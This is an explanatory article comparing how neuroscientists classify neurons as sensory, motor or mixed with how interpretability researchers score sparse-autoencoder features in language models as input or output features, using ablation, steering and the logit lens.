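# Sensory, Motor and Mixed Roles of Single Units in Neural Networks

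## What it means to call a unit sensory, motor or mixed

A neural network, in an animal or a computer, consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Researchers often call a unit sensory if its activity follows the network's input, motor if its activity drives the network's output, and mixed if it does both. The terms come from the anatomy of the nervous system, where they describe which way a cell's signals travel. Researchers also apply them to artificial networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, but there the terms have to mean something else because the units are not connected to sense organs or muscles.

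### Sensory cells, motor cells and interneurons

The textbook *Neuroscience* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) sorts nerve cells by the direction in which they carry information. Afferent neurons carry it toward the brain and spinal cord, efferent neurons carry it away, and interneurons act only locally within a circuit. Its example is the knee-jerk reflex. A tap below the kneecap stretches a muscle, which makes sensory neurons fire faster. Inside the spinal cord, their fibres excite the motor neurons of the extensor muscle, which contracts and straightens the leg. The same fibres also excite interneurons that inhibit the motor neurons of the flexor muscle, which would otherwise pull the other way.

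After the tap, the sensory neuron, the interneuron and the extensor motor neuron all fire faster. Someone with only the three firing records would struggle to tell which cell was the motor neuron, though the timing would help a little. An anatomist can identify it at once because its fibre runs to a muscle.

The share of cells in each class differs a good deal between animals. Pathak, Chatterjee and Sinha (2020), in *Developmental trajectory of Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system governs its structural organization*, examined the worm's 279 connected neurons, which control everything except the movements of the pharynx. Of these, 77 are sensory, 106 are motor, 83 are interneurons and 13 fit no single class. Motor neurons are thus the worm's largest class, whereas Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Nervous System Uses Signaling Circuits Composed of Multiple Neurons* describes interneurons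 as the largest group. The fruit fly does fit the textbook's description. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, reconstructed 139,255 neurons and found that 118,501 of them, or 85 per cent, have all their synapses inside the brain. The fly's head has only 106 motor neurons. Dorkenwald and colleagues add that afferent cells are generally brain inputs and efferent cells brain outputs, but the division is not strict, because most branches of a fly neuron carry both incoming and outgoing synapses.

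Every hidden unit in an artificial network lies between the input and the output, so by anatomical standards nearly all of them are interneurons, and the classification is no longer useful. Calling a hidden unit sensory or motor is therefore a claim about its function. A unit has a sensory role if the network's input explains its activity. It has a motor role if its activity changes the network's output in a way that someone can state. The effect must be specific enough to state because changing almost any unit disturbs the output somewhat. Physiologists similarly sort cells deep in the brain into visual and movement cells by recording from them while the animal looks and acts.

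### The units of a language model

Most current language models are transformers. The model's software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for every token in the vocabulary. That vector is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

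Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). In attention, several heads compare a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at that position and earlier ones, and bring over information from the positions that match best. In the MLP, the model multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. Each part adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the output matrix, or unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It then uses the logits to compute each token's probability of coming next.

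Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so a token's original embedding remains a term in the sum at every layer, and whatever a middle layer adds is a term in the vector that reaches the output matrix. Every unit therefore has a short path from the input and a short path to the output, as well as long paths through other layers, so its depth in the network is only a hint about its role.

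Neurons, directions and features in such a model can all be labeled sensory, motor or mixed. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, usually the MLP's, after the nonlinear function. A direction is any fixed axis in the space of a layer's activity, and its activity is the component of the layer's vector along that axis. A neuron is therefore a direction that lines up with one of the built-in coordinates. There are infinitely many other directions, so labeling units requires choosing a set of axes, and the labels may depend on that choice. Features are an attempt to choose the axes well.

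Researchers want better axes because neurons in language models tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A thousand-dimensional space can hold at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and these interfere little if only a few are in use at once. A network can then store more features than it has neurons, with each neuron helping to represent several of them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, say only that superposition "likely explains" why many neurons are hard to interpret, which seems suitably cautious.

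A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It rewrites a layer's vector $x$ as a sum of a few active features out of a large set:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad z = \sigma(a), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $e_i$ is column $i$ of the encoder's weight matrix, $d_i$ is row $i$ of the decoder's, and the numbers $b_i$ and the vector $c$ are learned offsets. The encoder turns $x$ into a long list $z$ of feature activities, most of which the function $\sigma$ leaves at zero. The decoder turns $z$ into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the two common ways of training the encoder and decoder. One minimises the squared error plus a penalty on total activity, $\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where a larger $\lambda$ makes more entries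 zero. The other drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $z$. The resulting features often have short descriptions, such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". Rewriting $x$ as features does lose some information. In an evaluation that Peng and colleagues review, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's own vectors across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player.

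Feature $i$ has two parts: column $i$ of the encoder matrix, which determines when the feature is active, and row $i$ of the decoder matrix, which is the vector the feature contributes when active. Earlier work mostly identified a feature with its decoder row alone. Liu and Deng treat it as the pair, arguing that the two parts do different jobs and that either may be interpretable without the other. If they are right, the distinction between sensory and motor roles already applies within a single feature. Language-model researchers also speak of input features and output features, with scores for each.

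Three tools recur in this work. The logit lens multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the vector makes more likely. For an SAE feature, the vector is the decoder row, normalised as the model would normalise it. For one feature at layer 27 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the top ten tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Ablation means setting a unit's activity to zero, or to its average, and recording what changes. Ablating feature $i$ to zero amounts to subtracting $z_i$ times its decoder row from the residual stream, without changing the model's weights. Steering means adding to a unit's activity during a run to change the output.

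Liu and Deng used ablation to check the lens. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 features per layer whose favoured tokens formed a coherent cluster and removed each one on the prompt that activated it most. As a control, they removed a second feature of matched size, active at the same position, whose tokens formed no cluster. The coherent feature had the larger effect on the logit in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer, with median shifts of 0.8 to 7.1 against 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. This is good evidence that the lens can pick out features with a real effect on particular words. But they tested each feature only on the prompt that activated it most, so the result doesn't show how much the feature contributes to ordinary text.

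### Three questions behind one label

Someone who calls a unit sensory or motor may be answering any of three questions:

1. What makes the unit active?
2. What changes when someone alters its activity?
3. Where does it sit in the wiring, that is, which components feed it and which take its output?

Questions about a unit's activity, effects and wiring each need their own kind of evidence. To study activity, researchers run many inputs and see which ones the unit responds to. To study effects, they ablate or steer the unit. To study wiring, they trace synapses in a brain or multiply weight matrices in a model. The answer to one question is a poor guide to the others. Liu and Deng point out that their ablations test what a feature writes into the stream, so they are the wrong test for claims about what its encoder detects. They also describe features that mainly affect attention by changing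 which earlier positions the next layer draws from. Such a feature may match no recognisable token at its input or output, so a researcher who looked only for words would find nothing.

The answers can also contradict each other. For example, a direction in an MLP's hidden layer might vary reliably with the grammatical number of the subject, while the second weight matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, maps that direction to exactly zero. A probe would find the property there, but later layers would not receive it from that direction. $W_{\text{out}}$ must map some directions to zero because the hidden layer is usually several times wider than the residual stream. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls such a direction disconnected. It also describes the opposite case, a dormant direction, along which activity hardly varies between inputs, although later layers would respond strongly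 if it did. Judged by what activates them, the disconnected direction looks like an excellent sensory unit and the dormant one appears to have no role. Forcing a large value onto each gives the opposite result, because only the dormant direction affects later layers.

The two can even combine to mislead. A common experiment, activation patching, takes the component along some direction $v$ (of length one) from a run on text A and puts it into a run on text B. If the component is $p_A$ in the first run and $p_B$ in the second, the output of the MLP changes by

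$$(p_A - p_B)\,W_{\text{out}}v$$

Patching along a disconnected direction has no effect because the second factor, $W_{\text{out}}v$, is zero, and patching along a dormant direction has little effect because the first factor, $p_A - p_B$, is nearly zero. But if the two directions are at right angles, patching along their sum, scaled to length one, can change the output substantially. The disconnected part supplies a large $p_A - p_B$ and the dormant part supplies a nonzero $W_{\text{out}}v$, so the output moves by half the variation along the disconnected direction times $W_{\text{out}}v_{\text{dormant}}$. The model does not use this combined direction in normal operation, but an experimenter would naturally conclude that it does, because the direction tracks the property and patching along it changes the output.

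*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example of this in a real model. Patching one MLP direction cut the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, by 46.7 per cent, while patching the entire MLP gave −8 per cent on the same measure. When a part has a far larger effect than the whole, the result should be treated with suspicion. Checking that the edited activity stays within a natural size does not guard against this problem, because the edit along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two runs.

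A milder version of the problem arises without patching. If an SAE feature is active on one token in a million, ablating it on ordinary text will almost always do nothing, because its value is already zero. Steering it may still change every sentence the model produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did something similar with a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Peng and colleagues describe the resulting chatbot, which always worked the bridge into its answers. Such an experiment shows what the later layers do with the signal if it arrives. A motor label based on steering alone doesn't account for how often the signal arrives in normal use.

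Wiring is also a limited guide to a neuron's role. In the fly, descending neurons run from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, and ascending neurons run from the cord to the brain. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, mapped the brain and cord of one animal and found that both kinds make substantial output connections in both places. It is therefore too simple to treat descending neurons as only carrying commands down and ascending neurons as only carrying sensation up. Both kinds influence most of the fly's effector cells (its motor neurons, hormone-releasing cells and nerves to the gut and other organs). "Influence" here is a score, calculated from synapse counts, for how much steady activity fed into one cell reaches another in a simple linear model. The score has no sign, so it does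 not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and Bates and colleagues say it is no substitute for experiments. A wiring diagram shows which cells are in a position to affect a muscle, but not when they do.

### Two meanings of "mixed"

The word "mixed" covers two largely unrelated findings. One is that a single unit has both sensory and motor roles. An SAE feature would be mixed in this sense if it became active on words about cold and also raised the logits of such words. The stretch-sensitive neuron of the knee-jerk reflex arguably qualifies too, because stretch makes it fire and its firing makes the extensor contract. Anatomists still call this neuron sensory, which is correct by their standard, but a functional standard can count as mixed some cells that anatomists class as only sensory or only motor.

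Even the anatomical classes sometimes overlap in one cell. *The Caenorhabditis elegans interneuron ALA is (also) a high-threshold mechanosensor* reports that a worm neuron long classed as an interneuron also senses touch directly, and lists three others, DVA, AVG and PVR, whose labels were revised in the same way. The original labels were incomplete because nobody had yet applied the right stimulus. Any label based on a failure to find a response carries the same risk.

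The other meaning of "mixed" is that a unit combines several sources of input. The worm's ASH neurons are the standard example. According to *Multisensory Integration in Caenorhabditis elegans in Comparison to Mammals*, they respond to high salt or sugar concentration (strictly, high osmolality), quinine, touch on the nose, heavy metals and repellent chemicals. Responding to several kinds of stimulus does not make ASH a motor cell, because all of them are sensory inputs. A comparable unit in a transformer would add up information from the current token and information that attention has brought from earlier ones. In a robot's controller, it might combine a camera signal with a reading from a joint.

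A unit can combine sources without being polysemantic. The stimuli that excite ASH come through different channels but have an obvious common meaning, since a worm should back away from all of them. A polysemantic neuron responds to things with no such connection. The difference between sources can also survive their convergence on one cell. High osmolality and nose touch both activate ASH, but the worm's response to osmolality depends on two types of receptor in the cells downstream, while its response to nose touch depends on only one of them.

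## How single neurons in animal brains are sorted into visual, movement and mixed cells

In most experiments on vision and movement, an animal sees a target and then looks at it or reaches for it. The eyes move about a fifth of a second after the target appears. A cell that fires in between may be responding to the target or preparing the movement. To find out which, physiologists have had to design tasks that separate the target from the movement.

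Most of this work concerns saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make from one point to another. Many cells in the areas that control saccades fire when a stimulus appears in one part of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. Many also fire before saccades into one part of space, called the movement field. The two fields often overlap, and when an animal looks straight at a target, the stimulus and the endpoint of the saccade are in the same place.

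### Separating the target from the movement

*Decoding Target Distance and Saccade Amplitude from Population Activity* shows why visual and movement activity can be hard to separate. The researchers recorded from 131 cells in the macaque's lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a small region of the parietal lobe. A central light went off, a target appeared to one side, and the monkey looked at it. Firing changed around the time of the saccade in 80 cells (61 per cent). This task cannot show how much of the change is visual, and the researchers presume that the activity carries both visual and movement information. They kept the task partly because it resembles everyday looking.

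Researchers usually separate visual activity from movement activity by making the animal wait between seeing a target and looking at it. In the version Lowe and Schall (2018) used in *Functional Categories of Visuomotor Neurons in Macaque Frontal Eye Field*, a monkey looks at a central point for half a second, and then a target flashes for about 17 milliseconds at one of eight positions around it. The monkey must keep looking at the centre for another 300 to 800 milliseconds, until the central point disappears, and then look at where the target was. The screen is empty by then, so a burst of firing just before the eyes move cannot be a response to light. Lowe and Schall looked for visual activity between 50 and 150 milliseconds after the flash, and for movement activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the eye movement.

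Many cells also fire during the delay between the target and the saccade, which makes them harder to classify. Batista (1999), a doctoral thesis on the parietal cortex, describes how Gnadt and Andersen found such cells in LIP. The monkey was sitting still in the dark, so the firing was neither a response to a light nor part of a movement. It could have been a memory of the target's position, attention to that position, or a plan to look there, because the target and the endpoint of the saccade were in the same place.

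The antisaccade task separates the stimulus and the eye movement in space. *LATER models of neural decision behavior in choice tasks* explains that the subject must hold back a saccade to a new stimulus and look the opposite way. If a visual cell and a movement cell both have fields on the right, each would fire in ordinary trials when the stimulus is on the right. In antisaccade trials, the visual cell should fire when the stimulus is on the right and the eyes go left, while the movement cell should fire when the stimulus is on the left and the eyes go right. However, the task is unnatural, and subjects respond more slowly than usual and sometimes look at the stimulus by mistake.

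A go/no-go task removes the movement on some trials. In an experiment by Kalaska and Crammond that Batista describes, one target colour signalled the monkey to reach and another signalled it to keep still. Cells in the premotor cortex, at the front of the brain, fired only if the monkey was going to reach. Cells in parietal area 5 fired for either colour, which made area 5 look more sensory.

Researchers can even use the animal's own inaccuracy. A monkey looking towards a remembered target usually misses slightly, so its gaze lands at a different position from the target. *Transition from Target to Gaze Coding in Primate Frontal Eye Field* compares how well each position, and a series of points between them, accounts for a cell's firing as the trial goes on. An earlier experiment by the same group found that visual responses in the frontal eye field follow the target and movement responses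 follow where the gaze lands. This approach doesn't require training the animal to look away from the target, but it depends on small differences that are harder to measure than whether a saccade goes left or right.

### Three kinds of cell in the frontal eye field

The frontal eye field is a part of the frontal lobe where weak electrical stimulation makes the eyes move. Yet according to *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex*, Bizzi found in the first recordings that most cells there fired in relation to eye position and only after a movement had begun, so these cells could not have started the movement.

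Bruce and Goldberg (1985), in *Primate frontal eye fields. I. Single neurons discharging before saccades*, gave trained monkeys several tasks and found that 54 per cent of the cells fired before saccades to a visible target. They then tested these cells with only the stimulus or only the saccade present. Forty per cent were visual cells, which responded to a stimulus whether or not the monkey looked at it and had no movement activity. Twenty per cent were movement cells, which fired as briskly before a purposeful saccade with no visible target as before a saccade to a light, and had weak or no visual responses. The remaining 40 per cent, the visuomovement cells, had both kinds of activity. When Bruce and Goldberg delayed the saccade, visual cells fired when the target appeared and movement cells fired before the eyes moved, as expected, but visuomovement cells varied in when they fired.

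The labels "visual" and "movement" are both somewhat simplified. About half of the visual cells responded more strongly if the monkey was going to look at the stimulus, so their response to the same light depended on the coming movement. The movement cells fired much less or not at all before saccades that the monkey made spontaneously, with no target or task, so their activity cannot be a general command to the eye muscles. *Memory-guided microsaccades* similarly reports that some neurons fired for tiny saccades to a remembered position but not for visually guided ones of the same size and direction. If the researchers had tested only visually guided saccades, they would have concluded that these neurons had no movement activity.

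Some cells also fired before the signal to make a saccade, if the monkey could predict which saccade it would have to make. Bruce and Goldberg found this anticipatory activity in 20 per cent of visuomovement and movement cells and in fewer than 2 per cent of visual cells. Only one cell had no other response. Anticipatory activity doesn't fit the "visual" or "movement" category very well, because it comes before both the signal and the saccade.

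Umeno and Goldberg (1997), in *Spatial Processing in the Monkey Frontal Eye Field. I. Predictive Visual Responses*, applied the 1985 criteria to 100 cells that fired before saccades and counted 32 visual, 48 visuomovement and 20 movement cells, which is close to the original result. Lowe and Schall, by contrast, studied 466 cells from three monkeys and counted 210 visual, 73 visuomovement and 16 movement cells, with the other 167 fitting none of the classes. Movement cells made up about 5 per cent of the classified cells, a quarter of the share Bruce and Goldberg had reported.

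The brain area is the same, so the difference probably comes from the methods. Lowe and Schall used a single task and counted a response only if a cell's firing rose more than six standard deviations above its resting average. They also excluded cells that fired fewer than five times a second at rest, which helps remove poor recordings but might also remove cells that are nearly silent until a movement is due.

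### From classes to a continuous index

Bruce and Goldberg noticed that their visuomovement cells formed a continuum, from cells in which visual activity dominated to cells in which movement activity did. They suggested that the division into three classes may be only a convenient way to describe the path from visual input to eye movement. Many physiologists now report a number instead of a class. In *Physiological correlates of a simple saccadic-decision task to extended objects*, which concerns the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control saccades, the number is

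$$\text{VMI} = \frac{V - M}{V + M}$$

Here $V$ is the cell's peak activity in the 100 milliseconds after the target appears and $M$ is its peak activity in the 100 milliseconds before the saccade. A cell with only a visual response scores +1, one with only a movement response scores −1, and one with equal responses scores 0.

A cell that reaches 40 spikes per second after the target and 10 before the saccade has an index of (40 − 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.6. A cell that reaches 25 in both windows has an index of (25 − 25)/(25 + 25) = 0. If the rate before the saccade stays at 10 and the rate after the target falls smoothly from 40 to 10, the index falls smoothly from 0.6 to 0. The formula doesn't mark a point where the cell stops being visual, so a researcher who wants classes has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, a cell with rates of 31 and 10 is visual (0.51) and a cell with rates of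 29 and 10 is mixed (0.49), although their responses to the target differ by only 2 spikes per second.

The index also depends on whether the researcher subtracts the resting rate. Suppose the cell that scored 0.6 fires at 10 spikes per second at rest. That is also its rate before the saccade, so it has no movement response. Subtracting the resting rate from both values gives 30 and 0, which raises the index to 1 and changes the cell's classification from mostly visual to purely visual.

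Chance also adds some uncertainty. Lowe and Schall had between 4 and 317 usable trials per cell. At rates of 40 and 10 spikes per second, a 100-millisecond window contains an average of four spikes and one spike, respectively. If spikes occur at random around those averages, an index of 0.6 calculated from average rates has a standard error of about 0.18 after 4 trials and about 0.02 after 317, so a cell with few trials could easily fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. A single ratio also cannot describe a cell that responds only to particular combinations of stimulus and movement, a property researchers call nonlinear mixed selectivity.

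Lowe and Schall looked for natural groups of cells using cluster analysis, which puts cells with similar firing patterns together without being told the classes in advance. They combined six ways of scaling the firing rates, four choices of what to measure and two definitions of similarity, and each of the 48 combinations gave a different result. The three combinations they describe in detail produced eight, six and five groups, and two of the three yielded no pure movement cells.

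Lowe and Schall then combined all 48 analyses, using the typical distance between each pair of cells, and obtained ten groups, with 43 cells left over. These groups differ in useful ways, such as whether the visual response comes early or late and whether firing continues through the delay. The number ten depends partly on how Lowe and Schall chose it. They took the largest number of groups that left no more than 10 per cent of cells ungrouped, counting only groups with at least ten members. Their analysis is good evidence that three classes leave out much real variety, but weaker evidence that there are exactly ten kinds of cell.

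### Attention or intention in the parietal cortex

The longest argument over these labels concerns the posterior parietal cortex, which lies between the visual areas at the back of the brain and the movement areas at the front. In 1975, Mountcastle and colleagues proposed that it contains a command apparatus for the limbs, hands and eyes. They had seen cells that fired strongly when a monkey reached for food and weakly when an experimenter moved the same arm. Three years later, Robinson, Goldberg and Stanton replied that attention was a better explanation, because the cells respond to stimuli even when the animal doesn't move and don't fire when it moves without a stimulus. Batista points out that the two groups agreed about the data, since both had found that cells fire most when an animal acts on something it sees.

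The wiring of LIP is consistent with either planning saccades or signalling to the saccade system where the interesting things are. LIP receives most of its input from visual areas and sends its output to the frontal eye field, the superior colliculus and, through the brainstem, the cerebellum.

In *Coding of intention in the posterior parietal cortex* (1997), Snyder, Batista and Andersen tested whether cells in this area signal an intended movement. A light flashed briefly in a dark room. The monkey had to remember the light's position and, after a delay, look there if the light was red or reach there if it was green. The researchers reasoned that a cell that only registers attention to a place should fire about equally in both cases. *Intention-related activity in the posterior parietal cortex* (Snyder, Batista and Andersen, 2000) reports that about two thirds of the cells fired significantly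 during the delay for only one of the two plans.

The remaining third fired for both reaches and eye movements. To test whether the monkey was covertly planning both movements, Snyder and colleagues had it reach one way and look the opposite way at the same time. In this task, the activity of about half of these cells reflected only one of the movements. Altogether, 84 per cent of the cells had delay activity that reflected the type of movement. This figure depends on a significance test, so a cell with one response just above the threshold and another just below it can count as specific to one plan.

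Colby and Goldberg objected that a reach might demand less attention than a saccade, which would lower firing in LIP. Snyder and colleagues replied that a neighbouring area, the parietal reach region, fired more for reaches than for saccades, whereas a general drop in attention should have lowered firing in both areas. In another experiment, a second flash at the same place either confirmed the plan or changed it. The reach region responded more to a green flash that changed the plan from a saccade to a reach than to an identical flash that confirmed a reach. LIP showed the same effect for saccades. Some response to the flash remained even when the cell's preferred movement was directed elsewhere, and Snyder and colleagues accept that this part may be visual or attentional.

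Gottlieb and Goldberg tested LIP cells with antisaccades in 1999. According to *Thinking in spatial terms*, most of the cells followed the position of the stimulus, not the direction of the coming saccade. The review adds that LIP cells respond when a stimulus appears even if the monkey is not going to look at it. However, Zhang and Barash later found that the signal could start out tied to the stimulus and shift towards the saccade during the delay. *The Effects of a TMS Double Perturbation to a Cortical Network* suggests that this late activity could still be a visual response, which the brain has remapped to the new position.

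These seemingly contradictory results are compatible because the two tasks test different things. In the reach-or-look task, the monkey always moved to where the corresponding light had appeared, so the task shows whether a cell's activity depends on which part of the body will move, but it cannot separate the position of the light from the goal of the movement. The antisaccade task separates those two positions, but it provides no information about reaches because the monkey always used its eyes. A cell that registered the position of a stimulus only when it mattered for a saccade would fit both results, and one side would call it intentional and the other attentional.

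Other experiments test whether LIP activity is enough to produce a saccade. Snyder and colleagues note that weakly stimulating LIP moves the eyes and that temporarily silencing it impairs saccades. But Brunamonti and Paré (2023), in *Neuronal activity in posterior parietal cortex area LIP is not sufficient*, used a task in which a stop signal sometimes told the monkey to cancel a saccade it was about to make. The movement-related cells in LIP fired the same way whether the monkey made the saccade or cancelled it, but activity in the frontal eye field and superior colliculus differs between the two cases. LIP may well contribute to saccades, but something further along must determine whether the eyes move.

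*No one knows what attention is* calls attention versus intention a failed dichotomy, and the evidence seems to support this. In *Simultaneous Representation of Saccade Targets and Visual Onsets*, Gottlieb, Kusunoki and Goldberg (2004) describe LIP neurons as both responding to objects that suddenly appear and showing sustained activity before saccades. Many of these neurons are mixed cells in the terms of the frontal eye field studies. Researchers still disagree about what to call the activity during the delay, and the answer depends partly on what one means by attention.

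### Mirror neurons

Mirror neurons have a double response that is harder to interpret. These cells, in premotor area F5 and parietal area PF of the macaque, fire both when the monkey performs a certain type of action, such as picking something up between finger and thumb, and when it watches an experimenter do the same thing. *Dancing in Your Head* describes how researchers came across them while recording from a monkey trained to take objects from a box. When an experimenter happened to make a gesture, cells in F5 became active as if the monkey had made it.

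Seeing and doing already happen on separate occasions here, so a delay or an antisaccade would be of little help. Researchers disagree about what the visual response is for. In one influential view, the monkey uses its own motor system to understand the goals of the actions it sees. The rival view, which *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* calls the associative hypothesis, is that the cells acquire their double response through experience of seeing and performing the same action together. This would explain why they respond to learned acts such as using tools, but it doesn't specify what the cells then contribute.

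*Learning to understand others' actions* argues that both views could be right. Mirror neurons may develop by association and later help the animal understand actions, so evidence about their origin cannot rule out this use. The logic is surely correct, but it doesn't show that mirror neurons are used this way. *Mirror neuron activity is no proof for action understanding* argues that nobody had shown it. A proper test has to measure the monkey's understanding separately from the firing of its cells, because treating the firing as a sign of understanding assumes the conclusion being tested. Extending the conclusion from monkeys to humans requires separate evidence.

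The motor half of the label also needs care, because a cell that fires during a grasp may help to produce it or may be responding to the sight or feel of the monkey's own hand. Testing the grasp in the dark would rule out sight, much as Bruce and Goldberg tested saccades in the dark. To show that the cell has a motor role, researchers would have to change its activity and see the grasp change. Evidence for a role in understanding would require a change in how the monkey judges the actions of others. The cell might both represent another animal's action and direct the monkey's own.

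### Movement signals in sensory areas

Several large surveys in mice have found that movements, including those unrelated to the task, affect activity well beyond the brain areas for movement and touch. These findings make it hard to maintain that visual and movement activity belong to separate parts of the brain with a border zone between them, though recordings from a few chosen areas can give that impression.

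The largest survey is *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups. It pooled recordings from 139 mice performing the same task in 12 laboratories, with 699 probe insertions covering 279 brain areas. The reported total of 621,733 neurons includes signals that mix several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses use 62,857 of these, from 201 regions.

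In the task, a stimulus of varying contrast appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to bring it to the centre. Trained mice chose correctly on about 81 per cent of trials. The errors, like antisaccades, are useful because the direction of movement does not match the stimulus. For each cell, Meshulam and colleagues compared trials that differed in one respect, such as the side of the stimulus, but had the same choice and other conditions.

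By this test, 0.5 per cent of neurons distinguished left from right stimuli in the first 100 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared, and 4 per cent distinguished left from right choices in the 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved. Some of the earliest choice signals appeared in visual areas of the cortex, at nearly the same time as in part of the thalamus. Because these signals came before the wheel moved, they must reflect the decision or the preparation of the movement, rather than the feel of the wheel or the stimulus sliding across the screen.

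Information about wheel movement was even more widespread. Meshulam and colleagues could estimate the wheel's speed from activity in 163 of the 201 regions (81 per cent), including visual ones. This result calls for more caution because the analysis included the first second after the wheel began to move. Turning the wheel moved the stimulus, so a visual area could carry information about wheel speed just by responding to what was on the screen. Meshulam and colleagues list other possible sources, including copies of motor commands, sensations from the limbs and a general rise in arousal. They also compared firing with video of the nose, paws, pupils and tongue. In most regions, more than half of the neurons correlated with at least one of these, so such a correlation is far too common to identify a motor cell.

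The small percentages are not directly comparable with the 40 per cent of visual cells in the frontal eye field. Bruce and Goldberg's percentages refer to cells that fired before saccades, in an area known for such cells. The mouse survey used probes placed on a grid, and the stimulus probably fell outside many cells' receptive fields. Even in the visual cortex, no more than about 10 per cent of neurons passed the test for stimulus side. The test would also have missed visual cells that responded equally to stimuli on either side.

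### Labels from wiring

Researchers who study worms and flies can also sort neurons by their connections. *Japanese studies on neural circuits and behavior of Caenorhabditis elegans* mentions the complete connectome, or wiring map, of the worm's 302 neurons. Labels based on such a map do not depend on a task, a firing threshold or the number of trials.

Labels based on a neuron's wiring and labels based on its activity agree best at the edges of the nervous system, where cells connect to sense organs and muscles. Deeper in the nervous system, wiring gives much coarser classes. Most of the fly's neurons are classed as interneurons, and the visual, movement and visuomovement cells of the monkey's frontal eye field would be too. Sorting cells by where they send their output would not help much, because the frontal eye field cells that project to the superior colliculus carry signals related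 to vision and memory as well as movement.

Cells can also be graded by their connections. The influence scores that Bates and colleagues calculated from the fly's synapses could in principle give each cell one value for its input from the senses and another for its effect on the muscles. The result would resemble the visuomovement index and would also need a cut-off. But it would describe what the connections allow, whereas $V$ and $M$ describe what a cell did in a particular task.

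Recordings can also show changes that a wiring map leaves out. During a single antisaccade trial, activity in LIP can shift in a fraction of a second from representing the stimulus position towards representing the saccade goal, while the connections barely change.

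## Input features and output features in language models

Physiologists mostly have to infer a cell's role from when it fires. In a language model, researchers can also set a unit's activity to any value and rerun the model on the same text, so they can give the unit one score for what activates it and another for its effect on the output.

### Two scores for one feature

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, call a feature an input feature if it mainly captures patterns in the text the model receives, and an output feature if it mainly influences the tokens the model generates. Both of their scores start from a list $\ell$ of the 20 highest-scoring tokens when they apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder row.

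For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature was strongly active, using records from Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features. In each sentence they note the token where the activity peaked. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction of them that also appear on the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap \ell|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they give the model the prompt "In my experience," and add a large amount to the feature's activity, ten times the activity of the most active feature on that prompt. Then they find the token from $\ell$ that the model now ranks highest as the next word, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$:

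$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

Here $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked 1,000th has a first factor of 0.996. In practice, the output score is therefore the rise in probability of one token.

Arad and her co-authors scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for totals of 2,600 and 4,200 features. One feature at layer 8 favours spelling variants of "primary" and is most active on the same word. Its input score is 0.822 and its output score is 0.000005. When they steered with it after the words "She saw a", a moderate push had no clear effect, and a large one made the model repeat "school" over and over. A feature at layer 22 favours "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Steering with it at a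 suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, while steering too strongly produced only the word "hair".

Most features resemble one of these two. Features in the first half of the layers tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tend to show the reverse. Only a few features score high on both. One of them, at layer 18, favours "contact" (input score 0.867, output score 0.215), and steering with it makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

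The "contact" feature may be another case like "primary", although it looks like a mixed unit. In both cases the model continues as if it had just read the word, but "lenses" happens to be further down the list of 20 tokens, whereas "school" evidently is not on the list. Arad and colleagues found the same tendency more widely in features with an input score of at least 0.1, which tended to produce words that commonly accompany their top token, whatever their output score.

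### What a low score means

The input score measures whether a feature is active on the same tokens that it promotes, not how well it detects something. A feature that responded only to "Ireland" and made "Dublin" more likely would be a perfect detector of "Ireland" but have an input score of 0. The "hair" feature may likewise respond very reliably to words that tend to come before "hair".

This also changes how to read the finding that features rarely score high on both measures. Text seldom repeats a word immediately, so a feature that was active on a word and strongly promoted the same word next would usually make the model's predictions worse. A feature that usefully predicts "hair" has to be active on the word before it. The finding may therefore follow partly from how language works, so it is only weak evidence that features which detect something in the text do not also drive the output.

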